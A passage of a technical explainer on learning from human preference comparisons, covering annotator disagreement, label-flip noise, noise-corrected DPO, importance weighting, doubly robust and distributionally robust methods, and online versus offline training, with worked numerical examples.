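Good coverage of responses is not enough if the annotators' tastes differ from those of the model's users, or if annotators sometimes click the wrong button. With unlimited data, every estimator fits the new labels after a label shift, even if the old ones were better. The losses differ in how they combine labels from annotators who disagree and in how random mistakes distort their scores.

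### Two groups of annotators

Suppose annotators come from two groups, and each group follows Bradley-Terry exactly. The first group scores response X above response Y by 4, so its members choose X 98% of the time. The second scores X below Y by 1 and chooses X 27% of the time. If the first group supplies a share a of the judgments, the pooled preference for X is

0.982a + 0.269(1 − a).

Most judgments favour Y when a is below 32.4%. The average score gap between X and Y is 4a − (1 − a) = 5a − 1, which is positive when a is above 20%. So when a is between 20% and 32.4%, most judgments favour Y although X has the higher average score.

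The conflict arises because the logistic curve flattens. If the first group's gap were 8 instead of 4, X would have the higher average score whenever that group made up more than 11% of annotators. The majority would still switch at 31.6%, because a preference of 98.2% has almost no room to rise. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) describes the same effect for rewards that are linear in features. When feature differences follow a normal distribution, the logistic fit is proportional to a weighted average of the annotators' reward weights in which the most consistent annotators count least.

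No loss can correct this from pooled labels. With a at 25%, X wins 44.7% of the judgments, the same share it would win if every annotator put Y ahead by 0.21. The average gap is +0.25 in the first population and −0.21 in the second. But with one anonymous judgment per person, both populations produce the same data, so any method must give the same answer for both.

How much this matters depends on whether a score gap measures strength of feeling. Under Bradley-Terry, a gap of 4 shows only that a person chooses the higher-scoring response very consistently, and people can be consistent about trivial things such as spelling. Treating the gap as strength of feeling is a further assumption. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, give an example where that assumption seems right. Most users of a college-admissions chatbot come from well-off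 families and would rather not read about grants for poorer students, but the few who need the grants lose a great deal if the chatbot stops mentioning them. Siththaranjan et al. also warn that it could be dangerous to cater to the people with the most extreme preferences.

### When pooled labels give the right order

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a judgment but is not an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity or the instructions. They prove that no algorithm can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Their proof assumes that each annotator always picks the response they value more. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to any continuous link function, including the logistic one.

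In one of their proofs, the average score gap stays fixed while the labels become almost uninformative. If every annotator scores X above Y by 1, X wins 73% of the time. If 1% of annotators score X above Y by 100 and the rest are indifferent, the average gap is still 1, but X wins only 50.5% of the time. As that 1% shrinks further and its gap grows to keep the average at 1, X's win rate gets arbitrarily close to 50%.

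Some conditions preserve the order of the averages. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the logistic fit recovers this order if all pairs are equally common and annotators' deviations from the average are independent across responses and have the same distribution for each response, apart from some unusual distributions. Aouad and colleagues instead assume that the deviations are symmetric, so that each annotator who deviates in one direction is matched by another who deviates equally in the opposite direction. The majority then prefers the response with the higher average score in every pair. Two groups of equal size always satisfy this condition, which is why gaps of +4 and −1 cause no conflict when each group supplies half the labels.

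Even then, a fitted score can reverse the order. An example from Shirali and colleagues has two groups of equal size and three responses.

| Response | First group's score | Second group's score | Average score | Average win rate, equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 4.5 | 52.4% |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 5.0 | 50.7% |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 46.8% |

In the pooled labels, response 2 beats response 1 in 50.2% of comparisons, response 1 beats response 3 in 57.5%, and response 2 beats response 3 in 52.0%. In each pair, the majority prefers the response with the higher average score. But if Bradley-Terry held, the first two rates would imply 57.7% for the third, so the pooled preferences do not follow the model even though each group's preferences do.

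When responses are sampled independently, logistic and least-squares fits rank them by average win rate, and therefore so do DPO and IPO with a free policy. They put response 1 first when the three responses are equally common. If responses 1 and 2 have equal shares of μ, response 2 ranks first only when response 3 makes up less than 3.7% of μ.

To see how common such reversals are, Shirali and colleagues estimated group scores from 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions. For 306 of the questions, changing how often each answer appeared in comparisons could change the ranking by average win rate, and for 136 it could change the top answer. In half of the 306 cases, moving less than 23% of the probability was enough. The data are survey answers, not comparisons of chatbot responses, and the scores come from a fitted choice model.

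Aouad and colleagues' *sign estimator* depends less on the mix of pairs. It chooses the scores that contradict the fewest judgments. Under symmetry, it therefore recovers the order of the averages on the compared pairs, including for response 2 in the example. They also tested it without imposing symmetry, on simulated personas based on real people. It disagreed with the population's average preferences 8% of the time, compared with 12% for the logistic fit.

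Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that when people report utilities directly, as in a rating, least-squares regression recovers average utility despite hidden context. This result does not apply to least squares on preference probabilities.

### Labels collected under different instructions

Instructions can matter as much as the choice of annotators. In HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic, annotators judged about half the pairs by helpfulness and the rest by harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one reward model on each half and a third on both. They tested the models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer, each with one harmful and one safe response. The model trained on helpfulness labels scored the harmful response higher 52% of the time, the one trained on harmlessness labels 4%, and the combined one 25%. The two halves also contain different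 prompts, so the instructions may not explain the whole difference.

Distributional preference learning gives each response a range of scores instead of a single score. In the simpler version, each response has a mean and a variance, and the model computes the probability that a score drawn at random for one response exceeds a score drawn for the other. A wide range suggests that hidden context affects the judgments. In the mean-and-variance version, the observed responses explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the combined data.

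A developer can then rank responses by a low point in the range. When the first percentile was used as the score, preference for harmful responses fell from 30% to 20% in this version and from 32% to 13% in another, while accuracy on helpfulness fell by at most two points. The impossibility result still applies to this method. In the mean-and-variance version, one response has the higher mean exactly when the model predicts that it wins more than half the time, so a model that fits the two-group example well would still put Y ahead.

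### How much average utility a method can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the harm by *distortion*, the worst-case ratio of the best average utility any permitted policy could achieve to the average utility the trained policy achieves. Each person has utilities between 0 and 1 and chooses y over y′ with probability σ(k(u(y) − u(y′))), where k, which they write as β, determines how sharply choices respond to utility. At k = 4.6, a person chooses a response with utility 1 over a response with utility 0 99% of the time.

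They prove that with one comparison per person and many responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D = (k/2) · (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k)),

which is 2.34 at k = 4.6. The proof hides one response among many. Suppose 2.3% of people value it at 1 and everything else at 0, while the rest value it at 0 and everything else at 0.01. Its average utility is 2.34 times that of any other response. But every pair splits 50 to 50, so the labels contain no clue to which response it is.

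Their bounds for particular methods depend on how the developer samples pairs and whether the policy's KL divergence is limited. Munos and colleagues' Nash learning uses no scores. It looks for a policy that no other permitted policy beats more than half the time.

| Setting | RLHF and DPO | Nash learning |
|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling, no KL limit | at most D², and at least about k when k is large | D |
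| Independent sampling with a KL limit | can grow exponentially with k | D |
| Other ways of choosing pairs | no bound that depends only on k | D |

At k = 4.6, D² is about 5.5. The Nash result holds for any data distribution that gives every pair some chance of appearing. It assumes a policy that can take any form and, for the exact figure, unlimited data.

The exponential case combines disagreement with policy shift. Suppose k = 10 and there are three responses, X, Y and Z. Nearly everyone values them at 0.1, 0 and 1 respectively, but one person in a thousand values them at 0, 1 and 0. Suppose also that 99.9% of the sampled responses are Z, so X and Y are almost always compared with Z. Y beats Z slightly more often than X does, 0.10% of the time against 0.06%, because of the few people who prefer Y. The logistic fit therefore scores Y above X, although X beats Y 73% of the time.

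If the reference policy produces X and Y about equally and almost never Z, a tight KL limit restricts the choice to X and Y. RLHF then chooses Y, which has an average utility of 0.001, even though X would give 0.1. Nash learning would compare X with Y directly. This example requires a comparison distribution very different from the reference policy. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the two are the same.

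### More than one label per annotator

The impossibility result assumes anonymous labels, so collecting more information about annotators can help. Shirali and colleagues start from an approximation to the pooled preference,

σ(m) + ½ · σ″(m) · V,

where m is the average score gap and V is the variance of the gap across annotators. DPO in effect keeps only the first term. Estimating V requires pairs of labels from the same person. From these, a second model learns how often one person makes both of two given choices. If the two comparisons are the same, this is the average squared preference, from which the spread follows.

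The correction improves the size of a gap more reliably than its sign. At m = 0 the second term is zero, so the formula predicts an even split whatever the variance. In the two-group example with a at 25%, the correction changes the gap from −0.21 to −0.35, although the true average is +0.25. The approximation is poor there because the groups are so far apart and unequal in size. In a small simulation with three equal groups, the correction shifted the policy towards the responses with the highest average reward.

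When every record has a label from each type of annotator, Shirali and colleagues recover the average score gap exactly by keeping only the records on which all types agree. On those records, the odds that everyone chose X rather than Y are the product of the individual odds, so their logarithm is the sum of the score gaps. For a population with one member of the first group to every three of the second, the sum is 4 − 3 = 1, and dividing by four gives the correct average, 0.25. However, all four annotators would agree on only 2.6% of such records.

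Shirali and colleagues prove that direct methods can't avoid this waste when there are more than three types of annotator. Any consistent loss that depends on the responses only through the trained and reference policies must then discard every record on which annotators disagree. They suggest instead training a reward model for each type, averaging the rewards and relabelling the data. This method uses all the labels.

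They also tested the loss on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with three simulated types of annotator that preferred long, short and medium-length text. Agreement with the average reward was 71.7%, compared with 67.4% for ordinary DPO. But they redrew the labels for each pair until all three types agreed, and the comparison doesn't count the labels they discarded.

### Random flips

Now suppose that annotators agree, but each label has a probability e, below one half, of being recorded the wrong way round. The preference probability p becomes

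p′ = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p), so p′ − ½ = (1 − 2e)(p − ½).

This is the same as letting a share 2e of the annotators toss a coin, so random noise is a special case of pooling.

Least squares on probabilities keeps the scores in the same order under this noise, whatever the mix of pairs. The noise shrinks every target by the same factor, and the scores shrink by that factor too because they are linear in the targets. For IPO, training on noisy labels is equivalent, with unlimited data, to training on clean labels with τ divided by 1 − 2e, where e is the flip rate. At a flip rate of 10%, a τ of 0.25 acts like 0.31, so a developer can compensate by lowering τ.

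Label noise shrinks large log-odds proportionally more than small ones. Suppose three responses have true scores of 0, 2 and 4, and labels flip with probability e = 0.1. The log-odds between neighbours fall from 2 to 1.42, and the log-odds between the first and last fall from 4 to 2.05. No scores fit all three pairs, because the two smaller gaps add up to 2.83 rather than 2.05. Noisy log-odds cannot exceed log((1 − e)/e), which is 2.20 here, however strong the true preference is.

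Under independent sampling, the logistic fit still gives the right order, because every average win rate moves towards one half by the same factor. Under other designs, flips can reverse the order. In the earlier example with true scores of A = 6, B = 5, D = 3 and C = 0 and only A-C, C-D and D-B comparisons, the logistic fit ranks A first without noise. With 10% flips, it puts A 2.18 above C but B 3.25 above C, and a flip rate of just over 0.5% is enough to put B ahead of A. Least squares on probabilities wrongly ranks B first with or without the flips.

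### Uneven noise

The advantage of least squares also depends on all pairs having the same flip rate. Suppose P, Q and R have true scores of 3, 2 and 0, and annotators compare every pair equally often. P is a long technical answer that is hard to judge, so its comparisons have a flip rate of 40% and the others have none. P then beats Q 55% of the time and R 59% of the time, while Q beats R 88% of the time. Q has the highest average win rate, so least squares and the logistic fit both rank it first. P and Q swap places in both rankings once the flip rate on P's comparisons exceeds 29%.

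P still wins both of its contests, because a flip rate below one half never reverses a majority. Zhang and Chen (2025) study the ranking that contradicts the fewest judgments in *Model-free Rank Aggregation in the Presence of Rater Heterogeneity*. They prove that the share of misordered pairs tends to zero if every annotator is more likely than not to favour the better response in each pair. The annotators can differ in reliability, and some pairs can be moderately more common than others. Finding this ranking exactly is NP-hard, so they use an approximate algorithm. Their condition excludes the two-group example, because the groups favour different responses.

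One-sided errors are worse because they can reverse majorities. Suppose a language model replaces the human annotators and picks the longer response in 20% of the comparisons where people would pick the shorter one. A longer response that people prefer 45% of the time then wins 56% of the time. Neither loss can distinguish this bias from a real preference for length.

### A DPO loss that corrects for flips

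If the flip rate is known, a developer can remove its effect from the logistic loss. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, replace DPO's loss ℓ(u) = −log σ(u), where u is the difference in implicit reward between the recorded winner and loser, with

[ (1 − e) · ℓ(u) − e · ℓ(−u) ] / (1 − 2e).

We can check this by averaging over the possible flip. With probability 1 − e, the label is right and the numerator is (1 − e)ℓ(u) − eℓ(−u). With probability e, the two responses are swapped and the numerator is (1 − e)ℓ(−u) − eℓ(u). When we weight these by their probabilities and add them, the ℓ(−u) terms cancel and the ℓ(u) terms sum to (1 − 2e)ℓ(u). Dividing by the denominator, 1 − 2e, gives ℓ(u), the loss on the clean label.

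Since ℓ(−u) = ℓ(u) + u, the corrected loss equals ℓ(u) − e·u/(1 − 2e). The extra term lowers the loss at a constant rate as the gap u grows. On a pair where the observed preference is p′, the loss is smallest when the model predicts (p′ − e)/(1 − 2e). If p′ exceeds 1 − e, that target is above 100% and the loss falls without limit. An unconstrained policy therefore diverges on any pair with a single judgment, whereas DPO's loss at least stays above zero. Chowdhury and colleagues avoid this problem in their guarantee by bounding the policy's parameters.

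Assuming the wrong flip rate can cause the same problem. The table shows the preference each method would learn for one pair with a true preference of 88.1%, after label flips at a rate of 10% have lowered the observed preference to 80.5%.

| Loss | Learned preference |
|---|---|
| DPO | 80.5% |
| Conservative DPO, assumed rate 10% | 74.4% |
| Corrected DPO, assumed rate 5% | 83.8% |
| Corrected DPO, assumed rate 10% | 88.1% |
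| Corrected DPO, assumed rate 20% | no minimum |

Conservative DPO, an earlier heuristic, adds the two losses with weights 1 − e and e instead of subtracting one from the other. This keeps gaps finite on unanimous pairs, but further shrinks preferences that label noise has already shrunk.

Chowdhury and colleagues assume a known flip rate in their theory and tune it by cross-validation in practice. If the held-out labels have the same noise, the validation measure matters. Ordinary logistic loss would favour no correction, because it is lowest when the model predicts the noisy preferences. Accuracy ranks models in the same order as it would on clean labels, but it ignores the size of the reward gaps, which the correction is meant to restore.

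Even with the right flip rate e, learning from noisy labels takes more judgments. For policies whose log-probabilities are linear in features, up to normalisation, the error bound grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2e), so reaching the same accuracy takes 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many judgments. That is 1.6 times as many at a flip rate of 10% and 25 times as many at 40%.

In their main experiment, a GPT-2 model learned to write positive film reviews from 10,000 pairs with 40% of the labels flipped. After 1,000 steps, the corrected loss reached an average reward of 0.99, the same as DPO on clean labels. Ordinary DPO reached 0.88, conservative DPO 0.83 and IPO 0.82. At this flip rate, IPO's target gaps are only a fifth of their clean size unless the developer lowers τ, so its low score does not contradict the result on order. The test also suited the corrected loss, because the preferred review always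 had the higher reward before the flips, so pushing the gaps ever wider did no harm.

*CompassDPO* (2026) reports less impressive results for the corrected and conservative losses in an experiment on safety judgments with flip rates of up to 30%. Both losses slowed DPO's decline, but their performance still dropped noticeably at the higher rates. A worst-case training method from *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) was the best of the existing methods, and *CompassDPO*'s own method did better still.

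## Correcting for a known or suspected shift

The noise-corrected DPO loss works only if the developer knows the flip rate. Corrections for other shifts also need information that is not in the comparisons, such as a target mix of pairs, the probabilities that the model that generated the responses assigned to them, a limit on how far the data might shift, or new judgments.

### Weighting pairs towards a target mix

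A developer who knows how often each pair should appear can reweight the existing judgments instead of collecting new ones. If a pair has frequency c in the data and t in the target, giving each of its judgments the weight t/c makes the expected loss equal to what it would be on data collected with the target mix. This is *importance weighting*, and it works for any loss that averages over judgments, including DPO and IPO.

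In the example where A beats B 55% of the time, A beats C 60% and B beats C 90%, all three pairs are equally common in the data. In the target, A-B pairs are four times as common as each other pair, so weighting counts each A-B judgment twice and every other judgment half. The unweighted logistic fit puts B above A by 0.29, while the weighted fit puts A above B by 0.05. With weighting, least squares on probabilities, and therefore IPO, also switches to ranking A above B, but least squares on log-odds still ranks B above A.

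The weights make the estimate noisier. With equal numbers of judgments on the three pairs, it takes about 19,000 judgments for A's weighted lead to be clear at the 95% level, compared with about 10,000 if annotators had seen the target mix. The dataset has only half as many A-B judgments as the target mix would, and counting each one twice adds no new information.

If the Bradley-Terry model holds, the weighted and unweighted logistic fits converge to the same scores, so weighting only adds noise. In the version of the example where A beats C 91.7% of the time, these weights raise the variance of the estimated gap between A and B by 9%. Weighting can still improve least squares on probabilities when Bradley-Terry holds.

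For language models, the weight of a pair can be very large. When the two responses are sampled independently, the weight is the product of two ratios, one for each response. If the target policy gives every token of a 100-token response a probability 5% higher than the original policy did, the ratio for that response is 131. A pair of such responses has a weight of about 17,000, so a single judgment can outweigh thousands of others. Developers can cap the weights, but the loss then no longer matches the target mix.

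The correction also requires choosing a target distribution. Under independent sampling, the logistic fit ranks responses by average win rate, so the target determines which opponents count toward that average. If the target is the trained policy's own output, it changes during training. Reweighting also cannot replace comparisons that annotators never made. If they never compared A with B, for example, reweighting the A-C and B-C pairs leaves the scores of A, B and C unchanged.

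Weights can correct a label shift if the groups' own preferences stay the same, but only when the dataset records who gave each judgment. Suppose two groups are equally represented in the dataset and prefer A to B 70% and 40% of the time. If the second group makes up three quarters of the users, weighting the first group's judgments by 0.5 and the second's by 1.5 gives the correct pooled preference of 47.5%.

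### Combining a preference model with importance weights

A developer could instead predict the missing comparisons with a preference model. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, combine the two approaches so that one can make up for errors in the other. They estimate a policy's *total preference*, the probability that its response is preferred to one from the policy that generated the data. IPO maximises the same quantity minus a penalty.

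The method has two ingredients besides the judgments. One is a preference model ĝ(y, y′), which predicts how often y beats y′. The other is an estimate π̂ of the policy that generated the responses, which gives the weight w(y) = π(y) / π̂(y). For a record with responses y₁ and y₂, let Z be 1 if y₁ won and 0 otherwise. The record contributes

½ · E[ ĝ(y, y₁) + ĝ(y, y₂) ] + ½ · ( w(y₁) − w(y₂) ) · ( Z − ĝ(y₁, y₂) ),

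where the expectation is over responses y from the policy π. The first term is the preference model's prediction. The second uses the model's errors on real judgments to correct that prediction. If the preference model is right, its errors average to zero and wrong weights do no harm. If the weights are right, the second term removes the preference model's bias.

The A, B, C example shows both cases. Suppose a uniform policy generated the data and the policy being evaluated always produces A, so its total preference is A's average win rate, 55%. The wrong preference model in the table predicts 50% for every pair, and the wrong estimate of the generating policy gives A a probability of one half instead of one third.

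| Preference model | Generating policy | Preference model alone | Importance weights alone | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 55.0% | 55.0% | 55.0% |
| Wrong | Right | 50.0% | 55.0% | 55.0% |
| Right | Wrong | 55.0% | 36.7% | 55.0% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 50.0% | 36.7% | 53.3% |

In the last row, the remaining error of 1.7 points is the product of the preference model's error, 5 points, and the relative error in the weight, one third. The general theorem has the same form. Xu and colleagues bound the shortfall in total preference of the policy that maximises their estimate, minus a KL penalty, by terms of order

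β + √(v/n) + v/n + (error in the weights) × (error in the preference model),

where v measures the complexity of the policy class. When Bradley-Terry holds, their bound for reinforcement learning with a reward model contains the reward error by itself, and their bound for DPO contains the reference-policy error by itself. These are upper bounds, so they do not prove that the doubly robust method always does better.

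The first term can be accurate even when the Bradley-Terry model is misspecified. Under independent sampling, a logistic fit with a free score for each response reproduces every response's average win rate, so its estimate of total preference is already right. The correction matters more when the scores come from a network and cannot vary independently, or when the preference model was fitted to another dataset.

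The theorem assumes that both responses are drawn independently from one sampling policy, and that the ratio of the evaluated policy's probability to the sampling policy's stays bounded. The second assumption again raises the problem of enormous weights, which Xu and colleagues cap in practice. The method also does not correct a label shift, because it treats the recorded judgments as the preferences to estimate.

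A test of the estimator used synthetic film reviews, where the true total preference of a DPO-trained policy was 68.1%. Random predictions served as the wrong preference model, and a model without fine-tuning served as the wrong generating policy. Over 500 simulations, the estimator's error stayed large when both were wrong, with little improvement beyond 800 records. The error fell substantially when either was right.

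They then trained policies on summarisation, with GPT-4o as the judge. With a Bradley-Terry preference model, their method beat the noise-corrected DPO loss in 65% of comparisons, conservative DPO in 63.5% and IPO in 98.5%. The margin over IPO is surprisingly large, given that both methods maximise the same quantity. The reference policy was misspecified in this test, which could have hurt IPO, but so could a poorly chosen τ. On a dialogue dataset, the Bradley-Terry version beat reinforcement learning 57% of the time and was about as good as DPO.

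### Training for the worst nearby distribution

Often a developer suspects a shift without knowing its direction. *Distributionally robust optimization* then trains the model for the worst case within a chosen distance of the data. It minimises

max over Q of E_Q[loss], with D(Q, data) ≤ ρ,

where Q is a distribution of records, D measures its distance from the data, and the radius ρ limits that distance.

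*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović, 2025) applies total variation distance, the share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into another, to reward models and DPO. In each batch, its algorithm moves weight from the records with the lowest loss to those with the highest. With ten records and ρ = 0.1, it drops the record with the lowest loss and counts the one with the highest loss twice.

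The choice of distance determines which shifts the method covers. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) develops one version of DPO with KL divergence and another with Wasserstein distance. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that a KL set only reweights the examples, while a Wasserstein set can also move them to nearby examples, with a penalty that the developer defines. A Wasserstein set can therefore add comparisons that are missing from the data, which reweighting cannot do, but its usefulness depends on whether the penalty reflects what people consider similar.

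On a single pair, robust training shrinks the preference towards an even split. If y beats y′ 90% of the time and ρ = 0.1, the worst distribution in the set has y winning 80% of the time, and an unconstrained model learns 80%. A 55% preference becomes 50%, because the set includes an even split. The squared loss gives the same results. So if the majority might switch to y′, robust training can bring the model to a tie but not to a preference for y′.

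With several pairs, the worst-case shift concentrates probability on the outcomes with the lowest predicted probability. The table compares two logistic fits to comparisons among A, B and C, with each pair equally common. The robust fit allows a tenth of the probability to move anywhere among the recorded pairs and outcomes.

| | Ordinary fit | Robust fit, ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 43% | 50% |
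| A beats C | 72% | 60% |
| B beats C | 78% | 60% |
| Average loss without a shift | 0.601 | 0.639 |
| Average loss under the worst shift | 0.726 | 0.680 |

Robust training does 0.038 worse than standard training if the distribution stays the same and 0.046 better under the worst-case shift. B's lead over A disappears once ρ reaches 6.7%, and at 16.7% the fit predicts an even split for every pair. The data cannot determine ρ, because ρ describes a shift that has not happened yet. If the real shift is larger than ρ, the guarantee no longer holds.

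Robust training also gives more weight to wrong labels on easy pairs, because those labels have a high loss. A radius meant to protect against a change in users can therefore make the model more sensitive to careless annotators.

The theorems cover the robust loss itself. For linear rewards, Mandal and colleagues prove that their algorithm gets within ε of the lowest robust loss after about 1/ε² steps, with batches of order 1/ε² up to a logarithmic factor. For policies whose log-probabilities are linear in features, up to normalisation, Xu and colleagues prove that the parameters converge at the rate n^(−1/4), where n is the number of judgments. Halving the error bound therefore takes 16 times as many judgments, instead of four times as many at the usual n^(−1/2) rate.

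Mandal and colleagues also make the reinforcement-learning step robust by giving more weight to prompts on which the policy's reward, after the KL penalty, is low. But comparisons between responses to the same prompt cannot show whether one prompt's rewards are higher than another's, so which prompts get more weight may depend on arbitrary constants in the reward model, a problem that robust DPO avoids.

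They trained models with 2 and 7 billion parameters on one collection of preferences and tested them on other datasets. They report better accuracy on average, with the largest gains in reasoning. Xu, Vemuri and colleagues trained Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on preferences from one reward model and evaluated them on different reward objectives. Their methods did better than DPO in these tests. Both papers use the logistic loss.

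*TPO* (October 2026) argues that earlier robust versions of DPO do not jointly cover changes in user groups, in prompts and in preferences given a prompt. It gives each kind of change its own part of the uncertainty set. A developer can then allow for a large change in prompts while assuming that preferences stay nearly the same, but must choose more than one radius. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* warns that the conservatism of robust methods can reduce average utility.

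### Collecting comparisons from the current policy

New judgments can supply information that reweighting cannot recover. *Online* methods, such as online DPO, keep collecting judgments on the current policy's responses, while *offline* methods use a fixed dataset.

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) compared online and offline methods in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, using the same squared loss, IPO, for both. They trained an 11-billion-parameter preference model to stand in for people and used it to label four datasets. The offline method trained a 770-million-parameter policy directly on these labels. The online method used the same labels to train a smaller preference model, which judged the policy's new responses. Neither method received further labels from the large model.

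At the same KL divergence from the starting policy, the online method generally won more often against a strong baseline, and its best result was higher on all four datasets. Tang and colleagues had tuned the offline method more extensively, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain the gap. Both methods eventually got worse as the policy moved further from its starting point. The small preference model also became less accurate on the online policy's later responses, so the quality of fresh labels from a model depends on how well its training data covers the responses it labels.

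They then trained an offline policy on all the pairs and labels from an online run, in shuffled order. The offline and online data now had identical coverage, but the offline results improved little, except on a dataset of chatbot comparisons. Training on pairs from the final online policy did not help much either, although those responses were much better than the original ones. Offline training worked better when at least one response in each pair came from the starting policy.

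The total loss on the shuffled data is the same in any order, so a policy of unrestricted form trained to the minimum would not depend on the order. Online training never minimises that total loss. Its pairs change with the policy, and a policy of limited form may fit the current pairs well while fitting the whole collection badly. This could explain the gap between online training and training on the shuffled data, as could incomplete optimisation. When Tang and colleagues replaced IPO with ordinary fine-tuning on the winning responses, training on the shuffled data did about as well as online training. With IPO, larger policies narrowed the gap in two of three tasks, which would fit either explanation.

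#### How coverage improves from one round to the next

Kim, Yun and colleagues (January 2026) explain in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* how online DPO can learn faster even without a special exploration strategy. They assume that Bradley-Terry holds, that the policy's log-probabilities are linear in features up to normalisation, and that the policy class contains the optimal policy. In each round, online DPO draws both responses from the current policy and minimises the DPO loss with the original reference policy.

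Let r be the distance between the current parameters and the optimal ones. The squared error after the next round is at most a constant times C(r)/n, where n is the number of judgments in the round and C(r) is the worst coverage ratio of any policy within distance r of the optimum. C(r) is at most e^(2r), so a more accurate policy yields more informative data, which reduces the error further.

Suppose n is large enough that the bound is 0.1 · e^r. Starting from r = 3, the error bound falls to 2.0, 0.75, 0.21, 0.12 and 0.11 over five rounds. Collecting all five batches from the starting policy would reduce it only to 0.90. But from r = 4, the first round gives a bound of 5.5, so progress is not guaranteed. Online DPO therefore still needs a starting policy that sometimes produces good responses, or a first batch large enough to include some.

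To bring the parameter error down to ε, offline methods need on the order of C/ε² judgments in the worst case, where C is the coverage ratio at the largest distance allowed, R. Online DPO needs on the order of

max( R²/ε², C · log(R/ε) ).

With C = 1,000, R = 7 and ε = 0.1, the two expressions are 100,000 and 4,900, ignoring constants and further logarithmic factors. Kim and colleagues call the difference in overhead exponential. That description applies only to the extra judgments that poor coverage requires, since both methods still need about 1/ε² judgments to average out label noise.

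The paper also proposes a sampler that avoids the dependence on C. Half of each batch comes from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution, chosen in advance to make the least certain prediction as precise as possible. Two rounds are then enough, each with about dR²/ε² judgments for d features. However, the developer has to solve a design problem over all possible responses to every prompt, which is impractical for a language model without approximations.

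#### Experiments with logistic and squared losses

Kim and colleagues tested online training with both DPO and REBEL, a squared-loss method. REBEL trains the policy so that changes in its log-ratios match differences between rewards from a reward model. Unlike individual preference labels, these targets have no sampling noise, so in theory learning is faster, until the reward model's own error limits further improvement.

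REBEL also resets the reference policy after every round, so the changes compound. With β = 1 and a reward gap of 1, one exact round multiplies the odds of the better response by 2.7, and five rounds multiply them by 148. A calibrated version subtracts part of the reward the policy has already learned.

The main test used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on UltraFeedback prompts, with a reward model in place of annotators. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where the starting model scored 32.0%.

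| Method | Loss | Fixed data | Online, round 1 | Online, round 3 | Online, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Logistic | 41.3% | 39.8% | 45.4% | not run |
| REBEL | Squared | 33.9% | 40.8% | 43.8% | 42.9% |
| Calibrated REBEL | Squared | not run | 39.0% | 42.7% | 44.1% |

Online training helped under both losses, and ordinary REBEL declined after its third round, which is consistent with the compounding. But each online round also added new responses and labels. In a related summarisation test, the offline policy trained on its first batch five times, while the online policy trained on five different batches. The online policy's advantage could partly come from having more labelled pairs, and the experiment does not separate this effect from the benefit of sampling from the current policy.

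#### Sampling without an exploration bonus

A policy that collects its own data might keep choosing familiar responses and miss better ones. Many theoretical methods therefore add a bonus for uncertain responses, the opposite of the pessimism used with fixed data. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the KL penalty can make this bonus unnecessary. In each round, its method draws one response from the current policy and one from the reference policy, refits the preference model by maximum likelihood, and adopts the optimal policy for the new estimate.

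The proof relies on the KL penalty limiting how far the optimal policy can move from the reference. For rewards between 0 and 1, the probabilities the two policies give any response differ by at most a factor of e^(1/β), so every candidate policy can still produce any response the reference can. The total shortfall over T rounds grows only as log T, multiplied by a factor that measures the complexity of the model class. The same approach works without Bradley-Terry scores if the goal is to find the policy that does best against its strongest opponent, with the KL penalty included.

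The drawback is a factor of e^(1/β) in the bound, which is 2.7 at β = 1 but about 22,000 at β = 0.1. For a fixed dataset, Wu and colleagues prove that a shortfall of ε requires about 1/ε judgments, but the factor there is at least e^(2/β), and the data have to cover everything the reference policy produces. In their simulations, which used six possible responses and β = 1, greedy sampling had an only slightly higher total shortfall than methods with a bonus. They did not test the smaller β common in language-model training, where the guarantee is weakest.

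#### New comparisons when Bradley-Terry fails

In Kim and colleagues' analysis, true scores exist, so the target is fixed. A, B and C have no true scores, so collecting new pairs also changes the answer. Suppose the reference policy is uniform and stays fixed, β = 0.5, and each round has unlimited judgments. The first round of DPO gives A 34%, B 61% and C 5%. The next batch contains few comparisons with C, so B loses most of its advantage and A moves ahead. After several more rounds, the policy settles at 52% for A, 42% for B and 6% for C.

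At β = 1, the process instead settles with A and B tied at three sevenths each, because the stronger penalty keeps C at one seventh. A larger β keeps C more common. In the limit of very large β, the pairs stay equally common and B remains ahead. With online data, β therefore affects both which response the policy prefers and how strongly.
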